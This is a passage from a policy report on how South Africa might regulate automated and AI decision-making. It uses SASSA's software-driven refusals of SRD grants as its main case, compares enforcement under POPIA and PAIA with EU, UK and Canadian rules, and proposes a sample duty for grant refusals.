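| Plain-language notice to people affected by AI | General notice when a body collects information, under POPIA | Notice that software helped make the decision |
| Human rights, gender and algorithm impact assessments | Personal information impact assessments under POPIA's regulations | Questions about discrimination and rights other than privacy |
| Published audits | Requests under PAIA for records that exist | New test results, without a request |
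| Named accountable official | Each body's information officer | Responsibility for the system's results, not only its data |
| Licences for high-risk AI, as an option | SAHPRA's licences for companies that make or import medical devices | Licences outside health care |
| AI ombudsperson | Information Regulator, SRD tribunal, Public Protector and courts | One office for complaints about AI |
| AI Regulatory Authority | Information Regulator and health regulators | Audits and certification across all sectors |

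The department wanted gender and human rights impact assessments "for all AI systems", which, taken literally, includes low-risk tools such as spelling checkers. This contradicts its principle of placing heavier duties on riskier systems. The draft also doesn't specify what happens if an assessment finds a problem. An agency could publish a finding that its fraud score may discriminate against people who share bank accounts, and continue using the score. Assessments would be more useful if agencies had to fix or justify such problems before using a system.

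Licensing could prevent some bad systems from reaching the public, but a licence is based on the product at one point in time. SASSA could still choose a harmful income limit after adopting licensed software. A second licence for X-ray software would also make the company prove much the same things to both SAHPRA and the AI authority. Parliament could avoid this by accepting SAHPRA's approval for clinical safety and leaving only other questions to the AI authority.

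An ombudsperson is the most attractive institution for someone like Nomsa, who can't afford a lawyer and doesn't know which statute SASSA broke. The department promised "redress" but didn't specify whether the ombudsperson could reverse a refusal or only recommend that SASSA reconsider it. Under PAJA, people must normally use internal remedies before going to court, and government lawyers might argue that a complaint to the ombudsperson is one of those remedies. An Act creating the office should state that people don't have to complain to it before going to court, because such a requirement could delay their cases.

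In February 2026, the department said it would not create a single AI regulator and would divide oversight among existing authorities, according to Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026). The April draft nevertheless included an AI Regulatory Authority, called an AI Regulatory Council in another passage. It also proposed a national AI commission, an ethics board, a safety institute, a monitoring centre and an insurance fund. The ethics board would "enforce ethical governance", but the department thought it might be a non-profit company, which could take enforcement action against a hospital only if a law or contract allowed it.

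The insurance fund would compensate people harmed by AI when liability is hard to establish. That would help the patient whose tuberculosis a program missed, who could otherwise spend years suing the clinic, the province and the vendor. But the department did not say where the money would come from, and it modelled the fund on the Road Accident Fund, whose liabilities have far exceeded its assets for years.

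Dividing supervision among existing regulators can leave some people without redress. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found this problem in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), because many UK regulators deal with some harms from AI but none coordinates the work. The committee also thought that powerful developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. South Africa could cheaply reduce the coordination problem by requiring any regulator that receives a complaint to send it to the right one. Limiting how developers pass on liability requires rules about contracts, especially when a public clinic buys from a foreign vendor.

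### What existing regulators can do

The Information Regulator had 112 employees in 2025. The *Information Regulator* page on Vulekamali, the government's budget portal, lists projected spending of R271 million for 2025/26. That figure calls for some caution because it comes to about R2.4 million per employee, which seems high for an office of this kind.

The Regulator received more than 3,800 complaints in the last reported year. If 1% of the 6.5 million people whom SASSA refuses the SRD grant each month complained, the Regulator would receive 65,000 complaints in one month, about 17 times that annual total. It could not investigate them individually, but one investigation of the bank check could deal with nearly all of them.

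The Regulator can impose fines of up to R10 million, but it normally has to issue an enforcement notice first, and it can't fine a body that complies before the deadline. An agency can therefore break the law for years, fix the fault after it receives a notice and pay no fine. The Electoral Commission and Lancet Laboratories have each paid R100,000, according to the law firm Michalsons, and a court reduced a municipality's fine from R500,000 to R250,000. A fine of R100,000 equals about 270 monthly SRD grants. The Regulator wants the power to impose fines as soon as it finds a breach.

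Fines against a grant agency are also poorly targeted, because they are paid with public money. An order to correct the system and reassess the people it refused would help those people more.

PAIA is even weaker than POPIA. Werksmans and Michalsons both explain that it provides no administrative fines, although Acts Online reported that the R10 million fine was available under both Acts. If a body ignores an enforcement notice, the Regulator has to lodge a criminal complaint against its information officer. The Regulator has asked for fines like those under POPIA and for the power to release information itself if a body ignores a disclosure order for 180 days. The power to release information would be particularly useful to someone who wants an agency's rules or error rates, since fining the agency wouldn't give them the document.

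Public bodies often fail to carry out even simple duties under these Acts. Werksmans reports that 417 of 853 public bodies (about 49%) had submitted their annual PAIA reports for the current cycle by 18 August 2026. In 2023/24, the figure was 33%. The Public Protector, which investigates misconduct in government, had not submitted its report. In 2025, only 41% of public bodies had registered their information officers, so a new duty to name an official responsible for AI might not achieve much without a penalty.

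Most of the enforcement the two firms describe concerns security breaches, direct marketing and access to records, and neither mentions a case under section 71. The Regulator has acted against government departments, however, including the Department of Basic Education, which it tried to stop from publishing school-leavers' results alongside their exam numbers. In December 2025 the High Court overturned the notices that the Regulator had issued to the department. The following June it also denied the Regulator permission to appeal, so the Regulator applied to the Supreme Court of Appeal. A dispute with SASSA could take as long, and the disputed rules would normally still apply to applicants in the meantime.

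The health regulators have stronger powers over individuals and companies than over systems. The Health Professions Council can suspend a doctor or remove her from the register, and practitioners' fees pay for much of its work. SAHPRA, which relies on company fees and a government grant, can act against a device company's licence. Neither power helps much if a provincial department chose the wrong cut-off for software that works as described. The Council for Medical Schemes supervises schemes directly and is funded by levies on them, but its investigation of racial discrimination took about six years to reach a final report.

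Courts have fuller powers than any of these regulators to set aside a decision or invalidate a whole check, but they can't easily monitor the replacement. Even if a judge finds that SASSA's software was unreasonable in 2023, somebody still has to test the version the agency uses in 2027. Parliament would do better to fund technical staff at existing regulators to do this testing than to pay for seven new offices, each with its own board and chief executive.

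### Rules in the EU, the UK and Canada

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on oversight. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias and override or stop the systems. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisations must also tell people when certain high-risk systems make or help make decisions about them. Under Article 86, a person who believes such a decision has seriously harmed her health, safety or rights can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

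These rules don't yet have much practical force. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027 either.

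The EU rules also wouldn't help Nomsa. A recital to the AI Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and SASSA's bank check fits that description. A South African law copied from the Act would therefore not cover the country's best-documented case of harmful automation.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 would cover Nomsa. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and it doesn't require a profile. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and the government can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. Nomsa would have a right to information about the decision, to make representations, to obtain human intervention and to contest the result. These safeguards are stronger than those in section 71(3) of POPIA, which don't include human intervention.

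But the UK Act also loosened the rules on automated decisions. Organisations may now make most such decisions if they provide the safeguards, though tighter limits apply when they use sensitive information such as health data. South Africa could adopt the safeguards without giving up the prohibition in section 71.

The UK Act leaves a lot to guidance. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, according to Stevens & Bolton's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026). It also plans a statutory code on AI and automated decisions and guidance for public bodies that buy AI, according to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO sets out plans for statutory AI code of practice*. South Africa's Regulator could do both. The guidance on buying may be more urgent, because an agency is unlikely to get a vendor to disclose how its model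 works after signing a contract that keeps this secret.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments and expressly includes rules-based systems. Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire about the system's risks and safeguards and publish the results. The answers place the system in one of four impact levels. Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. The duty to explain decisions also becomes more demanding as the level rises.

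Each level depends partly on how long the effects last and how easily they can be reversed. A department could class the loss of one R370 grant as moderate and temporary, and let software refuse Nomsa without human involvement. That level would be right for someone with savings but not for someone who can't buy food that month. The directive also doesn't bind Canada's provinces, which run most health services. It is a good model for a directive to South Africa's public service, though such a directive would have similar gaps.

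### Three South African positions

The department suggested a flexible "guardrails" approach, which sets limits and lets organisations decide how to stay within them, partly because South Africa is "resource-constrained" and partly because the future of AI is uncertain. Khusela Sangoni-Diko, who chairs Parliament's communications committee, also favours adaptive regulation. *Parly chairperson touts 'adaptive' regulatory regime* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that she told a symposium held by the technology investors Naspers and Prosus that governance should be an advantage and not a constraint on innovation.

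A flexible standard makes sense for technical methods, because a law that required one kind of attribution could soon be out of date. But it often takes more capacity to enforce than a fixed one. An inspector can check in a minute whether a refusal letter contains the income limit, the deposits and their dates. To decide whether a system is "sufficiently explainable", she has to consider its purpose, its users and the available alternatives, and the agency's lawyers can dispute every step. A state with few inspectors therefore has a good reason to prefer simple, specific duties for its most common decisions.

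Others want a higher standard. In the SRD appeal, the Global Center's counsel, Mokgoroane, called individual and intelligible reasons a constitutional minimum. Mokgoroane was discussing the grant, not the draft, but on this view "sufficient explainability" is too weak if an agency can meet it with a general description of its software. POPIA also uses the word "sufficient" but ties it to a purpose, so the word itself isn't the main problem.

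A third position is to make existing law work first. Olorunju thinks incoherence among South Africa's laws is a bigger problem than a shortage of them. This fits the evidence on reasons, because PAJA already entitles a refused applicant to most of what an explanation duty would give her. It also fits the draft, which, according to DLA Piper, the department intended partly to give effect to POPIA and PAIA. Enforcing these laws would help many people sooner than a new Act would. But even perfect enforcement wouldn't give Nomsa a clear right to know that software refused her, or to have a person review the refusal. A new duty should concentrate on these gaps.

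### A sample duty for grant refusals

The minister could add the following duty to the SRD regulations. The wording is illustrative, and the explanation after each clause gives its basis in existing law.

1. *These rules apply whenever software decides or recommends that SASSA should refuse, suspend or stop a grant, even if an official confirms the result.* PAJA already covers such decisions however SASSA makes them. The clause extends section 71 of POPIA by dropping the requirements that a decision be solely automated and involve a profile.

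2. *If one deposit or database entry would exclude the applicant, SASSA must tell her before deciding and give her seven days to reply free of charge.* This applies section 3 of PAJA. It adds a fixed period for the reply, and limits the step to cases where a reply is most likely to change the result. SASSA would have to justify skipping it for other applicants under section 3(4).

3. *Every refusal must set out the rule, each fact that counted against the applicant, its source and the calculation, and must disclose that SASSA used software.* The grant regulations already require reasons, and *Phambili* explains what adequate reasons contain. The disclosure about software is new and comes from the department's proposal for plain-language notices.

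4. *SASSA must give these reasons in the official language the applicant chose, by text message, by phone or at an office.* The closest model is the language duty in section 6 of the National Health Act. Extending this to grants would be a real addition.

5. *If the applicant asks, an official with the power to reverse the refusal must consider any new evidence and decide within 15 days.* This builds on the High Court's order about appeal evidence and on section 71(3) of POPIA, but neither guarantees that a person will read what the applicant sends.

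6. *If SASSA fails to give reasons or misses the deadline for a review, it must pay the grant for that month.* This clause would give people a benefit similar to PAJA's presumption against unexplained decisions, but without a lawsuit.

7. *SASSA must keep the data and the version of the rule behind each refusal for three years. Every three months it must publish the error rate in a random sample of refusals, signed by a named official.* The first sentence sets a fixed period for POPIA's existing duty to keep such records. The duty to test and publish is new.

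Clause 5 would cost the most. If SASSA received a million requests a month and officials spent 15 minutes on each, it would need about 1,560 reviewers. Assuming each reviewer costs R25,000 a month, the total would be R39 million a month, a little over 1% of what SASSA pays out in SRD grants. The number of requests might fall once people could see from their notices that a refusal was correct, or rise once reviews started to succeed.

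Clause 6 will probably attract the most opposition, because it would pay some people who don't qualify. If SASSA missed 1% of a million deadlines, it would pay 10,000 people R370 each, or R3.7 million that month. Unlike a fine, the payments would go to the people who had waited too long, and they would not depend on whether the Information Regulator had time to investigate.

None of these clauses would get Nomsa her grant under the present income rule. An official could accept that her aunt's R300 was a gift but would still have to refuse her, because the regulations count every deposit as income. SASSA's published error rate wouldn't include her case, since the software had applied the rule correctly. For her to qualify, the minister would also have to adopt the High Court's definition of income.
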